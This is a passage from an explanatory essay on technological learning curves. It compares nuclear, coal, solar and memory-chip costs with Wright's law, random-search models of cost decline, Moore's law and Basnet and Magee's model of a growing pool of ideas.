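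Regulation probably explains only part of the rise. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) applied a cost equation like the one for solar modules to American plants and found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, even though the reactor hardware was supposed to be the same. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs outside that hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. At recent plants, workers installed materials up to 13 times more slowly than the industry expected.

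These findings suggest that reactors built to a standard design are less alike than they look on paper. A utility can order the same reactor twice, but the second site has different ground, different contractors and perhaps new workers. If drawings change after construction begins, crews wait or redo their work while the project keeps paying their supervisors. Design changes also delayed airplane factories, but at a reactor site they can idle thousands of people for months.

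Nuclear construction costs rose in France and the United States, but not everywhere. The best-known studies of these two countries cover less than a third of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. In South Korea, overnight costs fell by about half between the first reactor, begun in the early 1970s, and those begun in 2008. The country started with imported designs, then settled on a standard one of its own and built it repeatedly, usually in pairs and for a single utility.

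That is the pattern one would expect if repetition lowers costs. But France also had one utility and built in series, so these conditions are evidently not enough. South Korea kept its main design for longer and built at a steadier pace, while France cut back its orders in the 1980s because it had too much capacity. It is impossible to tell from only two countries which of these differences mattered most.

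### Coal and the price of fuel

Coal-fired power stations show another way for costs to stop falling. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) reconstructed the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*. The cost of building a station fell from 1902 to 1970, as one would expect of an improving technology. It then rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls, and levelled off. Fuel followed a different course, because its cost per kilowatt-hour is

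(price of coal + transport) / (energy in the coal × efficiency of the station)

The earliest coal power stations turned less than 3 per cent of the coal's energy into electricity, and by the 1960s the average was about 33 per cent. That improvement alone cut the fuel cost of a kilowatt-hour by more than 90 per cent. The average then barely changed for decades. Typical modern designs have a theoretical limit of around 46 per cent, so even a perfect station of this kind would cut the fuel cost by only another 28 per cent.

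With efficiency flat, the cost of fuel depended on the price of coal, which had risen and fallen for over a century without a lasting trend. McNerney and colleagues argue that this is to be expected of a traded commodity, since traders could profit from any price movement they could predict. Cheaper power stations would lower the cost of electricity for a while, but it could not fall below the cost of the coal, which would vary with the market.

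Solar modules also contain a traded commodity, silicon, but a commodity stops costs from falling only when engineers can't find ways to use less of it. Silicon prices soared during a shortage between 2005 and 2008, but manufacturers could keep reducing the amount they needed. The 2018 data imply that a watt of capacity took about 86 grams of silicon in 1980 and about 6 in 2012. Silicon's share of the module's cost fell from 37 to 14 per cent.

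### Products from factories and work on site

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, explain differences in learning rates by the complexity of a technology's design (how many parts it has and how strongly they affect one another) and by how much builders have to adapt it to each place or customer. Solar modules, which are simple and nearly the same everywhere, have high learning rates. Nuclear plants are complex and need adapting to their sites, and their learning rates are low or negative. Wind turbines fall between the two.

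The reasoning is plausible. If a part affects few others, engineers can improve it without redesigning the rest, and a mathematical model of how interacting components slow improvement rests on the same idea. When a product is the same everywhere, every factory can use a better way to make it. But complexity and customisation are hard to separate from other differences between these technologies. Complex plants are also large, slow to build and more heavily regulated. An analyst who already knows which technologies became cheaper may be tempted to call those simple.

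Measuring production in watts also hides the difference in how many units are built. A reactor of 1.6 gigawatts has the same capacity as more than five million of the modules typical in 2012. A factory making that many modules can test a new coating on a few of them and discard the failures, whereas a utility that builds one reactor finds out years later whether a change was a good idea, and may have ordered several more by then.

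Solar modules and their installation make a better comparison, because they have shared the same growing market. Besides modules, a working system needs an inverter, which converts their current for use on the grid, and mountings, wiring, labour and permits. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues found that these other costs had fallen less than those of modules. Many of the components depend on the site, and installation time and wages depend on local firms. Inverters, which are made in quantity in factories, were an exception and contributed a large part of the saving.

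*Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (2023) reports that practices such as installation and permitting improved more slowly than hardware. Improvements in these practices also spread less readily between places, so countries that started with inefficient procedures kept them, and these soft costs became a larger share of a system's price. A cheaper module can lower costs in every country that imports it, but a town that issues permits faster doesn't speed up permitting elsewhere. Comparing hardware with soft costs within solar systems supports the argument about customisation more directly than comparing solar panels with reactors, which differ in many other ways.

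It also suggests how a nuclear programme might do better, by repeating one design and moving work from the site into factories. France plans to try repeating one design again. According to ITIF (2025), an American technology-policy think tank, President Macron called in 2022 for six reactors of a new design, the EPR2, with an option for eight more. France's previous reactor, at Flamanville, was the only one of its type in the country, and by 2011 its expected cost had already risen from €3.3 billion to €6 billion.

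Six reactors give little room for learning even if all goes well. With a learning rate of 10 per cent, which would be good by nuclear standards, the sixth would cost 24 per cent less than the first. If EDF changed the design after the third and lost the experience gained, the saving would never exceed 15 per cent.

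## Why searching for improvements within one design can give a power law

The estimate for six French reactors is based on the assumption that each doubling of the number built cuts unit cost by the same percentage. Practice, better tools and larger factories can explain why costs fall, but not why they should fall by the same percentage between the 10th and 20th units as between the 10,000th and 20,000th. Henderson admitted that the experience curve, like gravitation, lacked an adequate explanation.

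Muth (1986) objected in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* that existing theories of the curve either disagreed with the main facts or assumed what they were supposed to explain. In Muth's alternative, people try new ways of doing a job at random and keep the cheapest one so far, without having to get steadily better at anything.

### The cheapest of many attempts

Suppose there are countless ways to do a job, with costs that range evenly from $0 to $100. After t attempts, the factory's cost is the smallest of t random numbers. Those t numbers divide the range into t + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the smallest number lies at the end of the first gap. The average cost is therefore

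100 / (t + 1)

The cost is $10 after 9 attempts and $1 after 99. Once the number of attempts, t, is large, doubling it halves the cost, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

At a cost of $20, one attempt in five finds a cheaper method, which costs $10 on average. At $10, only one attempt in ten succeeds, and it brings the cost down to about $5. On average, each success halves the cost but takes twice as many attempts as the last. Wright's law describes the same pattern, with units produced in place of attempts.

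A learning rate of 50 per cent is much too fast for most products, but good methods may be scarcer than in this example. Let the chance that a random method costs less than c be proportional to c^γ when c is small. With γ = 1, halving the cost makes a better method twice as rare, and with γ = 2 it makes one four times as rare. After t attempts, the best cost so far is typically one that about one attempt in t would beat. This means that t × c^γ stays roughly constant, and so

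c ∝ t^(−1/γ)

The learning rate is 29 per cent for γ = 2 and 21 per cent for γ = 3.

Random search does not always produce a power law. In work on economic growth, Jones (2022) proves a theorem about how the best of many draws depends on the number of draws and on how quickly very good draws become rare. Costs can keep following a power law only if cheaper methods exist all the way down to zero. If no method costs less than $20, only the part of the cost above $20 can follow a power law, and the total levels off.

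Cost also levels off if the number of methods is finite, as Muth assumed. Suppose there are only 100 methods, which cost $1, $2 and so on up to $100, and workers sometimes try the same one twice. The cheapest method they have found costs $9.60 on average after 10 attempts and $1.57 after 100. After 1,000, they have almost certainly found the $1 method, and further searching saves nothing. On a log-log plot, the curve is nearly straight at first and then flattens.

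Muth considered the predicted leveling-off of costs an advantage of the theory. According to Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, he argued that costs for fixed designs do level off and eventually stop falling. Random search can also account for a slow start and irregular progress, since a factory may go a long time without finding an improvement and then make a large saving.

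### Changing several parts at once

A real factory has many jobs, and a change to one can make another more expensive. If a shop cuts a part more roughly to save time, the people who fit it may have to file it down. Auerswald and colleagues (2000), in *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation*, therefore treated production as a recipe of linked steps. They simulated learning on the shop floor and could reproduce observed experience curves with the right parameter values. Because the model had six parameters, this match is fairly weak support for it.

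McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simplified the recipe model enough to derive the power law mathematically. In their version, a product has many components, which can be physical parts or steps in a process. Changing any component affects the costs of d components, counting itself. Each attempt at improvement has three steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
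2. Draw new random costs for all d components that it affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than the old total. Otherwise, keep the old ones.

Let c be the current total for one such group. The new total can be below c only if every one of the d new costs is below c. The chance of this for one component is proportional to c^γ, so for d independent draws it is proportional to c^(γd). Requiring their sum to be below c as well changes this chance only by a constant factor. When an attempt succeeds, it lowers the cost by a certain fraction of c on average, and that fraction does not depend on how large c is. The average change per attempt is the chance of success multiplied by the size of the saving:

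dc/dt = −K × c^(γd) × c = −K × c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant. Dividing by c^(γd + 1) and integrating gives

c^(−γd) = γdK × t + constant

When t is large, the constant hardly matters, and

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

All components are in the same position, so the cost of the whole product falls in the same way. If the number of attempts rises in proportion to the number of units made, n can replace t, which gives Wright's law with a learning exponent of

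b = 1/(γd)

With γ = 1 and d = 3, b is one-third, so the progress ratio is 2^(−1/3), or 0.794, and the learning rate is about 21 per cent. This is the "minus one-third curve" that RAND's economists tested on wartime airframes.

To see where the 21 per cent comes from, suppose each of three linked components can cost anything from $0 to $1 with equal probability, and together they now cost 60 cents. The chance that three new costs add up to less than 60 cents is 0.6³/6, or about one in 28. Once the total falls to 30 cents, the chance of beating it is 0.3³/6, or about one in 222. Success is then one-eighth as likely, so the next halving of cost takes about eight times as many attempts. That is three doublings of the number of attempts, and cutting the cost by 20.6 per cent with each doubling halves it after three.

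More links between components make learning slower. With γ still at 1, the learning rate is 50 per cent when each component affects only itself, 13 per cent when d is 5 and 7 per cent when d is 10. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate. A product with a thousand parts in small independent groups eventually improves as fast per doubling as one with ten parts, although it takes longer to reach that rate.

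That slow start appears in the full solution,

c(t) = c(0) × (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd))

where t₀ is larger for a product with more components. On log-log paper the curve is nearly flat until t approaches t₀, and then it becomes a straight line. The formula has the same shape as the Stanford Research Institute's, with its allowance B for experience with earlier airplanes, but here the shift arises without any such experience. An estimator who fitted B to a factory's records could therefore mistake a slow start for knowledge carried over from an older product.

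### Bottlenecks

In most products, some components have more links than others. A component can become cheaper when engineers change it or another component that affects it. Over many attempts, most of its improvement comes from the change that affects the fewest components, because such a change is the most likely to succeed. For example, if changing a bracket affects five components and changing a bolt affects only two, including the bracket, then changes to the bolt will determine how fast the bracket gets cheaper.

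The component that is hardest to improve eventually determines the learning rate of the whole product. If every change that affects a casting involves at least four components, the casting's cost falls by only 16 per cent per doubling when γ is 1. Other parts may improve by 29 per cent, but as they get cheaper, the casting makes up a growing share of the total cost, as raw material does in an airplane.

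Bottlenecks could also explain why some cost curves are smooth and others fall in steps. McNerney and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations for each of three designs with seven components. In one design, four components were equally slow to improve, and their fluctuations largely averaged out. In another, a single component was much slower than the rest, so total cost stayed almost the same for long periods and then dropped sharply whenever that component improved.

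### From attempts to units made

The derivation shows that cost falls as a power of the number of attempted changes. Wright's law follows only if people try a fixed number of changes for every unit they make. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that cumulative production is a stand-in for effort, and that investment, research spending or time might be a better one. If attempts rose only with the square root of cumulative production, the exponent b would halve, and the 21 per cent learning rate would fall to 11 per cent.

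Earlier factory studies give little reason to expect a fixed number of attempts at improvement per unit produced. At the car plant Levitt and colleagues studied, managers dealt with reported problems about every two weeks, however many cars the plant had built in that time. At the chemical maker, research projects depended on expected sales. Random search could still describe what happened once people in either place started looking for savings, but that would not mean production was the cause.

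Another difficulty is that the Liberty ship yards all built the same ship, but Searle found learning rates from 12 to 24 per cent. If attempts rose in proportion to ships built, γd would have to be about 5.4 in the yard that learned slowest and 2.5 in the one that learned fastest. γd could differ between yards because they organised the work differently and γ depends partly on how good people are at finding improvements. But then the structure of a product cannot determine its learning rate by itself.

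McNerney and colleagues also assume that the links between components never change. Engineers can sometimes remove links, for instance by standardising the joint between two parts so that they can change one without changing the other. Jessika Trancik, one of the model's creators, told MIT News that engineers could use its principles to "design for rapid innovation". In the model, reducing d from 4 to 3 would raise the learning rate from 16 to 21 per cent. But the engineer Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee review, argues that physics limits how many links engineers can remove. Machines that carry power need closely matched parts, often have to use one part for several purposes to save space, and produce side effects such as waste heat.

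The least realistic assumption is that people search at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts. Suppose instead that engineers modify the current method, and that one change in ten saves 1 per cent of the current cost, however cheap the product has become. The first 1,000 attempts cut the cost by 63 per cent, and the next 1,000 cut the remaining cost by 63 per cent again. Cost then falls by a constant percentage with each attempt instead of each doubling of attempts, so there is no power law. The power law depends on improvements getting harder to find at the right rate, which the assumption of random draws guarantees.

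Knowledge helps a search more when the possibilities follow a pattern. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, contrasts this kind of search with one among random possibilities. If the possibilities are random, trying one reveals nothing about the others, so a searcher can do no better than keep track of what has failed, and progress depends on how fast people can run tests. If they follow a deeper pattern, someone with a better theory can identify promising methods that nobody has tried. Cunningham concludes that artificial intelligence would help little with random possibilities and a great deal with patterned ones. A factory probably faces both kinds, since an engineer can calculate whether a thinner bracket will hold but may have to try a new assembly sequence to find out whether it saves time.

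### The missing direct test

Engineers already record which parts of a product affect which others in a table called a design structure matrix. One published example covers 13 components of a car's brake system. McNerney and colleagues proposed calculating d from such tables for many technologies and checking whether a higher d goes with slower learning, but they did not run this test.

It would be hard to do well, because nobody can measure γ independently. An analyst would have to assume that γ is the same for every technology or that the differences average out. The value of d also depends on how finely engineers divide the product. Listing "electrical system" as one component will give a different d from listing every wire and switch.

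A 21 per cent learning rate is weak evidence for the model, because many combinations of γ and d produce it. For example, a single component with γ = 3 and no links gives the same curve as γ = 1 and d = 3. Malhotra and Schmidt's observation that complex technologies improve more slowly agrees with the model, but the technologies they compared also differ in other ways. A straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence too, since it can also appear when cost and production each follow an exponential trend for unrelated reasons.

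Random search is still a useful explanation because it shows that a power law can arise without any special property of human learning. Basnet and Magee use the result about linked components in a different model, in which the pool of ideas keeps growing.

### Curves that level off

McNerney and colleagues gave every component an unlimited supply of possible improvements, so in their model costs never stop falling. Economists and psychologists often use a learning curve that does have a limit. As Jovanovic (1995) describes it, a worker's efficiency q rises in proportion to the distance that remains to a ceiling:

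dq/dt = r × (q_max − q)

Here t is time, r is the speed of learning and q_max is the ceiling. Suppose output per hour starts at 1, the ceiling is 4, and the worker closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap every month. Labour per unit falls by 68 per cent in the first year and by a further 16 per cent in the second. It can never fall below a quarter of its starting value. This model uses r for how fast people learn and q_max for how much there is to learn, whereas Wright's law uses the single exponent b for both.

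The evidence on plateaus is mixed. Alchian saw no sign of one in wartime airframe production. Elshaw, Badiru and Harris report in *Learning Curve Analysis in Department of Defense Acquisition Programs* that three-quarters of the learning curves Nicholas Baloff later studied for capital-intensive processes levelled off, while those for labour-intensive processes did not. Muth's theory could explain the difference if machines leave people fewer things to vary. But a plant with expensive machinery may also stop looking for improvements sooner, because each change costs more to try.

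Elshaw and colleagues expected an S-shaped curve, which flattens out at the end, to fit better than a power law. They tested it on five stages in the production of the US Air Force's Advanced Tactical Fighter, which became the F-22, against four formulas based on the power law. The most flexible of these was

hours = M + A × (n + B)^(−b)

where M is a minimum that hours never fall below, A is a constant, and B shifts the curve sideways. G. W. Carr proposed this version in 1946. It was the best or among the best in all five cases, and the S-curve never was, mainly because it could not follow the steep drop over the first few airplanes. For wing assembly, Carr's formula reduced the typical error from 1,925 hours with the ordinary power law to 1,264.

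Even so, four of the five processes levelled off. The clearest case was the carbon-fibre wing skins, which were made by a programmable tape-laying machine. The hours they took stopped falling at about the 60th airplane and averaged 477 from there to the last, the 195th. An ordinary power law fitted to the whole run overestimated the hours at the start of this stretch and underestimated them at the end. An estimator who extended that curve to another few hundred airplanes would have expected further savings, although the hours had already stopped falling.

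A plateau does not prove that a factory has run out of possible improvements. The wing-skin makers had found a satisfactory process and kept it, so they may have stopped looking for a better one. Hirschmann's aircraft subcontractor also reached a plateau, which ended when its customer intervened. The M in Carr's formula is also an unreliable guide to the lowest possible cost. Elshaw and colleagues found that the fitted constants often had values that made no practical sense, even when the curve matched the data closely.

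The best-fitting curve also depends on whether hours are plotted against the number of airplanes or against time. For final assembly of the rear fuselage, Elshaw and colleagues found that Carr's formula fitted better than the S-curve when they plotted hours by airplane, but the S-curve fitted better when they plotted them by delivery date. The early, slow stage of production made only about 9 per cent of the airplanes but took 42 per cent of the programme's time, so a drop in hours that looks almost vertical when plotted by airplane took years. The S-curve by date and Carr's formula by airplane fitted about equally well, so we cannot tell from these records whether hours fell with the number of airplanes or with time.

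## Computer chips and other technologies that improve through new designs

When the labor hours needed to build one airplane model level off, engineers can still design a better model. Basnet and Magee point out that "Wright did not look at improvement due to new designs".

Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, compared successive designs instead. In 1965 he observed that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its computing, was doubling at regular intervals. In 1975 he put the interval at two years. This became known as Moore's law, and forecasters now use the name for any technology whose performance rises, or whose cost falls, by a constant percentage a year:

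Q(t) = Q(0) × e^(kt)

Here Q is performance, t is time in years and k is the rate of improvement. If performance doubles every two years, k is about 0.35, which means growth of 41 per cent a year. The formula does not include the quantity produced.

Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. *Too cheap to matter* (2026) reports that the most complex chips have more than 200 billion. The count has therefore doubled about 26 times in 55 years, which is close to Moore's rate. But transistors no longer shrink on Moore's schedule, according to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), and manufacturers now also raise the count by joining several pieces of silicon in one package.

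A transistor count also leaves out cost. The simplest chips are extremely cheap, which *Too cheap to matter* attributes to long-established factories that need little or no further investment. The most advanced chips need expensive research and new factories. An old chip can therefore be cheap both because people have learned to make it and because its maker has already paid for the factory.

### Seven generations of memory chips

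In memory chips, progress within a design can be separated from progress between designs. Dynamic random access memory, or DRAM, holds the data a computer is working on. Manufacturers introduced it in generations, each with four times as many bits as the last, from the 4K chip (about 4,000 bits) to the 16M chip (about 16 million). Within a generation, different firms' chips were practically interchangeable, so each generation comes close to a fixed design. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, followed seven generations from 1974 to 1992, using quarterly shipment data from 32 firms.

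Chip makers have to discard faulty chips, which may be as many as 90 per cent of output early in a generation and fewer than 10 per cent later. If the cost of processing a batch stays the same, this drop in faulty chips alone cuts the cost of a usable chip to a ninth. Engineers use the results of each batch to adjust the process for the next, which is much closer to learning by doing than the chemical maker's research was.

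Irwin and Klenow had no figures for costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. In their main estimates, a firm with market share s has the cost

cost = price × (1 − s/1.8)

where 1.8 is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. This cost is net of the future savings a firm expects from the experience it is gaining. A firm that is alone in selling a new chip has a cost of 44 per cent of the price. Once rivals have reduced its share to 18 per cent, its cost is 90 per cent of the price. The price can therefore halve between those two points without any fall in cost.

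With this correction, learning rates ranged from 14 to 29 per cent and averaged 20 per cent. The usual figure in policy studies at the time was 28 per cent, which was based on industry-wide prices from the 1960s and early 1970s.

A chip that a firm made itself added more than three times as much to its experience as a chip made by a competitor. But a firm's competitors together had typically made more than three times as many chips as it had, so in total they contributed more, much as other yards' ships did for the Liberty ship builders. Foreign competitors' output helped as much as domestic competitors' output, so a government that subsidised its own chip makers would also have helped their foreign rivals. Japanese firms did not learn faster than others, although some analysts had explained their success that way.

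Some of the estimates behind the 20 per cent average are unstable. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average fell only to 18 per cent, but the rate for the 1M chip dropped from 18 per cent to 1 and the rate for the 4M chip rose from 19 to 32. The equation for the 4M chip also implies, implausibly, that its cost would have risen by about 17 per cent a quarter if experience had stopped growing. Within a single generation, experience and time evidently rose too closely together for their effects to be separated reliably. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM makers, found smaller learning effects after allowing for firms making several products, and larger effects early in a chip's life.

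Irwin and Klenow also tested whether output of one generation made the next one cheaper. The effect was large enough to matter in practice in only two of seven cases. Making a 4K chip contributed about a third as much to learning to produce the 16K as making a 16K chip did, and making a 256K chip contributed about an eighth as much to learning to produce the 1M as making a 1M chip did. In the other cases the effect was close to zero or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Consistent with these results, seven firms successfully entered the market with the 64K chip without having made its predecessor, while five others left.

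These figures probably understate what chip makers carried forward. Irwin and Klenow allowed each firm a different starting cost in each generation, and that cost could already reflect general know-how from earlier chips. Still, a firm's volume in one generation did little to predict how cheaply it would make the next. With product cycles of three to five years, a firm that cut prices to gain experience, as the Boston Consulting Group advised, had little time to profit from it.

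### Where the next curve starts

Suppose a firm makes a 64-kilobit memory chip whose unit cost follows an 80 per cent curve. The chip costs $20 once the firm has made a million and $5.24 once it has made 64 million. The firm then replaces it with a 256-kilobit chip, which also follows an 80 per cent curve and costs $40 once the firm has made a million.

| Chips of that type made so far | Old chip | Old chip, per kilobit | New chip | New chip, per kilobit |
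|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $20.00 | 31.3 cents | $40.00 | 15.6 cents |
| 8 million | $10.24 | 16.0 cents | $20.48 | 8.0 cents |
| 64 million | $5.24 | 8.2 cents | $10.49 | 4.1 cents |

After the firm has made a million of the new chips, they still cost nearly twice as much per kilobit as the old chip now does. This early disadvantage is one reason it is hard for a firm to abandon a standardised product like the Model T. The new chip matches the old one's cost per kilobit after between seven and eight million units, and at 64 million it costs half as much. To reach that cost with the old chip, the firm would have had to make about 550 million of them.

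The new chip's $40 cost cannot be predicted from the old chip's curve. It depends on how small engineers can make the circuits and how many steps the new process needs. If the new chip had cost $80 after a million units, its costs per kilobit would have repeated the old chip's.

The 16M chip held about 4,100 times as many bits as the 4K chip. If the two had cost the same to make, the cost per bit would have fallen by the same factor. A single design on an 80 per cent curve would need more than 37 doublings of cumulative production to match that fall. A firm that had already made a million chips would have to bring its total to about 170 quadrillion.

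### Progress before the first sale

A technology can also improve before anyone sells it. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee described significant improvements in technologies with hardly any production experience, in a 2015 study cited by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017) also cite the study, in *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of “learning by doing”*, and note that the improvements came with deliberate research and development. Wright's formula cannot describe such progress because it ties every fall in cost to an increase in units made.

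Processors made from two-dimensional semiconductors, materials one or a few atoms thick, are a current example. *Chips in the Flatland* compares the three that researchers have demonstrated so far with Moore's law. Doubling the transistor count every two years would have given a 2025 processor about 1,840 transistors, and actual growth has been comparable. These processors are now about as complex as the Intel 4004.

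Three prototypes are a very short series, and more transistors do not necessarily mean a lower cost. The prototypes' designers can also draw on what the silicon industry already knows about digital circuits. Production experience with another product may therefore have mattered, as a defender of Wright's law could argue, but that does not help a forecaster choose a value of n for a processor that nobody has yet manufactured in quantity.

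In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) collected performance data for 28 fields of technology, such as electric motors and magnetic resonance imaging, and plotted the logarithm of performance against time. A straight line accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in every field. They then used patents as a measure of effort and fitted a power law relating performance to effort, as in Wright's law. The power law accounted for less than half of the variation in nine of the fields.

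Two exponential trends together produce a power law, as in the imaginary solar industry where nobody learned from producing. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. But no power law can fit if performance keeps growing exponentially while the yearly number of patents, the measure of effort, stays flat. Magee and colleagues found that the power law fit poorly in the fields where patents had not grown exponentially, even though performance had.

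This is good evidence that patents are a poor measure of effort, but much weaker evidence against using cumulative production. Magee and colleagues had production and revenue figures only for integrated circuits. In the nine fields where the power law failed, factory output may have grown steadily while patenting did not.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in the working paper of the same title, concluded that Moore's law describes long-term progress better than experience curves do when the data come from several designs, but that experience curves may be more relevant to one design made in one factory. The memory chips fit this distinction well. The data for the 28 fields describe successive designs, so they test only the conclusion about Moore's law.

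### A growing pool of ideas

Performance in the 28 fields improved at rates from 3 to 65 per cent a year, so the time it took to double ranged from about 23 years to little more than one. Basnet and Magee built a model to explain both the exponential growth and the differences in rate between fields.

The model begins with a pool of design ideas, such as using reflections inside a glass fibre to carry light along it. In each period, inventors try to combine every idea with one other, and a fraction P of the attempts produces a new idea. A pool of N ideas makes N/2 pairs, so after one period it contains

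N × (1 + P/2)

ideas. If P is 0.25, the pool grows by 12.5 per cent per period. Ten ideas become about 32 after ten periods and 105 after twenty.

Combining a fixed set of basic ideas cannot produce new ideas forever. If each basic idea can appear only once in a combination, five basic ideas allow a pool of at most 31 ideas, and ten allow 1,023. In the model, advances in science supply new basic ideas, and better instruments help science advance. When Basnet and Magee simulated a pool that started with five basic ideas and rarely gained another, it stalled repeatedly and grew at a third to a half of the usual rate.

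All fields draw on the same pool of ideas, but some can use them more easily than others. Basnet and Magee took this part of their model from the one by McNerney and colleagues, in which changing one component affects d components. If the pool doubles, performance also doubles when d is 1, but rises by only 26 per cent when d is 3. The earlier model gave Wright's law because the number of attempted improvements rose with production. In Basnet and Magee's model, that number rises with the pool of ideas, which grows exponentially over time, and nearly the same mathematics gives Moore's law.

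Physical size also matters. If engineers halve the dimensions of a transistor, about four times as many fit into the same area and each can switch about twice as fast, so computing power per unit of volume rises roughly eightfold. With an industrial vessel such as a blast furnace, doubling the dimensions makes the volume eight times as large and the surface four times as large. Since cost depends mainly on the surface, capacity per dollar only doubles. Basnet and Magee express this with an exponent A, which is 3 for the transistor and 1 for the vessel. The rate of improvement is then

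k = A × K / d

where K is the growth rate of the pool. With K = 0.118 per year and d = 2, performance doubles about every four years for the transistor and every twelve for the vessel.

The model gives the right kind of growth and a plausible reason for different rates, but its numbers are largely untested. Integrated circuits have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Basnet and Magee estimate that A is three to four times as large for circuits, so differences in d would have to account for the remaining factor of about two. They acknowledge that a real test would need at least ten technologies, not two. They also report that their separate study, which used patents to estimate how much components interact, supported the predicted effect of d. Patents measure this interaction only indirectly, but using them avoids the need to draw up a table of components for every product.

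A more serious difficulty is that the exponential growth depends on the assumption that inventors try to combine every idea in every period, and so make more attempts as the pool grows. If they could make only five attempts per period, a quarter of which succeeded, the pool would gain 1.25 ideas each time and its percentage growth would keep slowing. Basnet and Magee recognise that this assumption is critical, and support it with the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and the number of engineers. In their version of Moore's law, time stands in for a growing worldwide research effort, just as cumulative production may stand in for research at a single firm.

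The effort that matters here is general rather than specific to a field. In earlier work on the same 28 fields, Benson and Magee found no relation between the number of patents in a field and how fast it improved, as we would expect if every field uses a common pool. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, have since used patent data to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 fields. Researchers can now compare far more fields, but tests of the model still need independent measurements of performance.

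### Rising prices in India

New designs can also hide the effects of learning. Dosi and colleagues studied Indian manufacturers between 1988 and 2012 and compared each product's inflation-adjusted price with the total quantity the firm had made. For each doubling of that quantity, prices fell by about 23 per cent for washing machines, 14 per cent for refrigerators and 11 per cent for cars, but rose by about 8 per cent for helmets and 35 per cent for generators.

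Dosi and colleagues think the products whose prices rose had improved. A firm could cut the cost of making a machine from $100 to $64, then replace it with a better one whose cost falls from $150 to $96. An analyst who counted both as the same product could find that cost rose with experience, although the firm had become more efficient at making each machine. One Indian firm's price for discs jumped in 2000, probably because it had switched from CDs to DVDs.

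The firms' spending partly supports this explanation. In all four groups of industries that Dosi and colleagues compared, firms that spent more on research were more likely to have prices that rose with cumulative output. In three of the four, firms that invested more in plant and equipment were more likely to have prices that fell. That makes sense if research mainly improves products while new equipment mainly makes them cheaper to produce. The exception was science-based industry, where firms may use new equipment mostly to make new products.

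The data contain no measure of quality. Firms that do research may also charge higher margins, for instance because customers trust their brand. Dosi and colleagues showed that prices closely follow costs, but could check this only for firms with a single product. The generators may simply have become larger, in which case the price of each could rise while the price per kilowatt fell.

### Can Wright's law cover new designs?

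A defender of Wright's law could reply that we should use different units, measuring generators in kilowatts and memory in bits, as analysts measure solar modules in watts. They could add that cumulative production can represent every kind of effort, including work on new designs, because sales pay for research.

The invented memory chip shows the limits of the first argument. When the firm has made 64 million of each type, it has produced five times as many kilobits as it had at the changeover. An 80 per cent curve for kilobits predicts a cost of 4.9 cents each, which is fairly close to the 4.1 cents in the table. But if the new chip had cost $80 after its first million, a kilobit would still cost 8.2 cents, without the 40 per cent fall that the curve predicts. A curve in bits stays straight only if engineers keep finding good enough new designs, and having made more bits does not guarantee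 that they will.

The learning rate also depends on which measure of performance the analyst chooses. Suppose a new computer costs the same as the old one but has twice the speed and four times the storage. Its cost per unit of speed has fallen by half and its cost per unit of storage by three-quarters, so the same sales history gives two learning rates. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) acknowledge that no single number can describe a technology's performance. They use the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit for all the technologies they compare, but note that a unit, such as a transistor, may itself change over time.

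Despite these problems, measuring performance is better than counting products whose quality changes. It works well for solar modules because buyers mainly want electricity, and a watt from a new panel does the same job as a watt from an old one. It works less well for cars or helmets, where buyers want several things.

The argument that production can stand for all the effort put into a technology is strongest where research depends on expected sales. Chip makers, for example, need a large market to recover what they spend on research and new plants. But two-dimensional processors improved without commercial sales of their own, and the mixed record of patents shows that one measure of effort can rise while another stays flat. If defenders of Wright's law count the silicon industry's experience, or all research everywhere, towards a new processor, it is very hard to think of an improvement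 that would contradict the law.

The defence also weakens the usual advice to produce more. Suppose a government wants cheaper memory when the firm has made 64 million of the old chips. Ordering another 64 million would lower the cost per kilobit by 20 per cent. Ordering 16 million of the new chips would provide the same number of kilobits, at a final cost per kilobit about 22 per cent below the old chip's at the time of the order. If the new chip had the $80 starting cost, its final cost per kilobit would instead be about 56 per cent above the old chip's. A curve that counts only kilobits gives the same forecast in all three cases.

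Moore's law has the same problem, because a forecast based on time also depends on a continuing supply of new designs. If chip makers stopped paying for research and new factories, the number of transistors on a chip would not double again in two years.

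## How well the law has forecast the costs of more than fifty technologies

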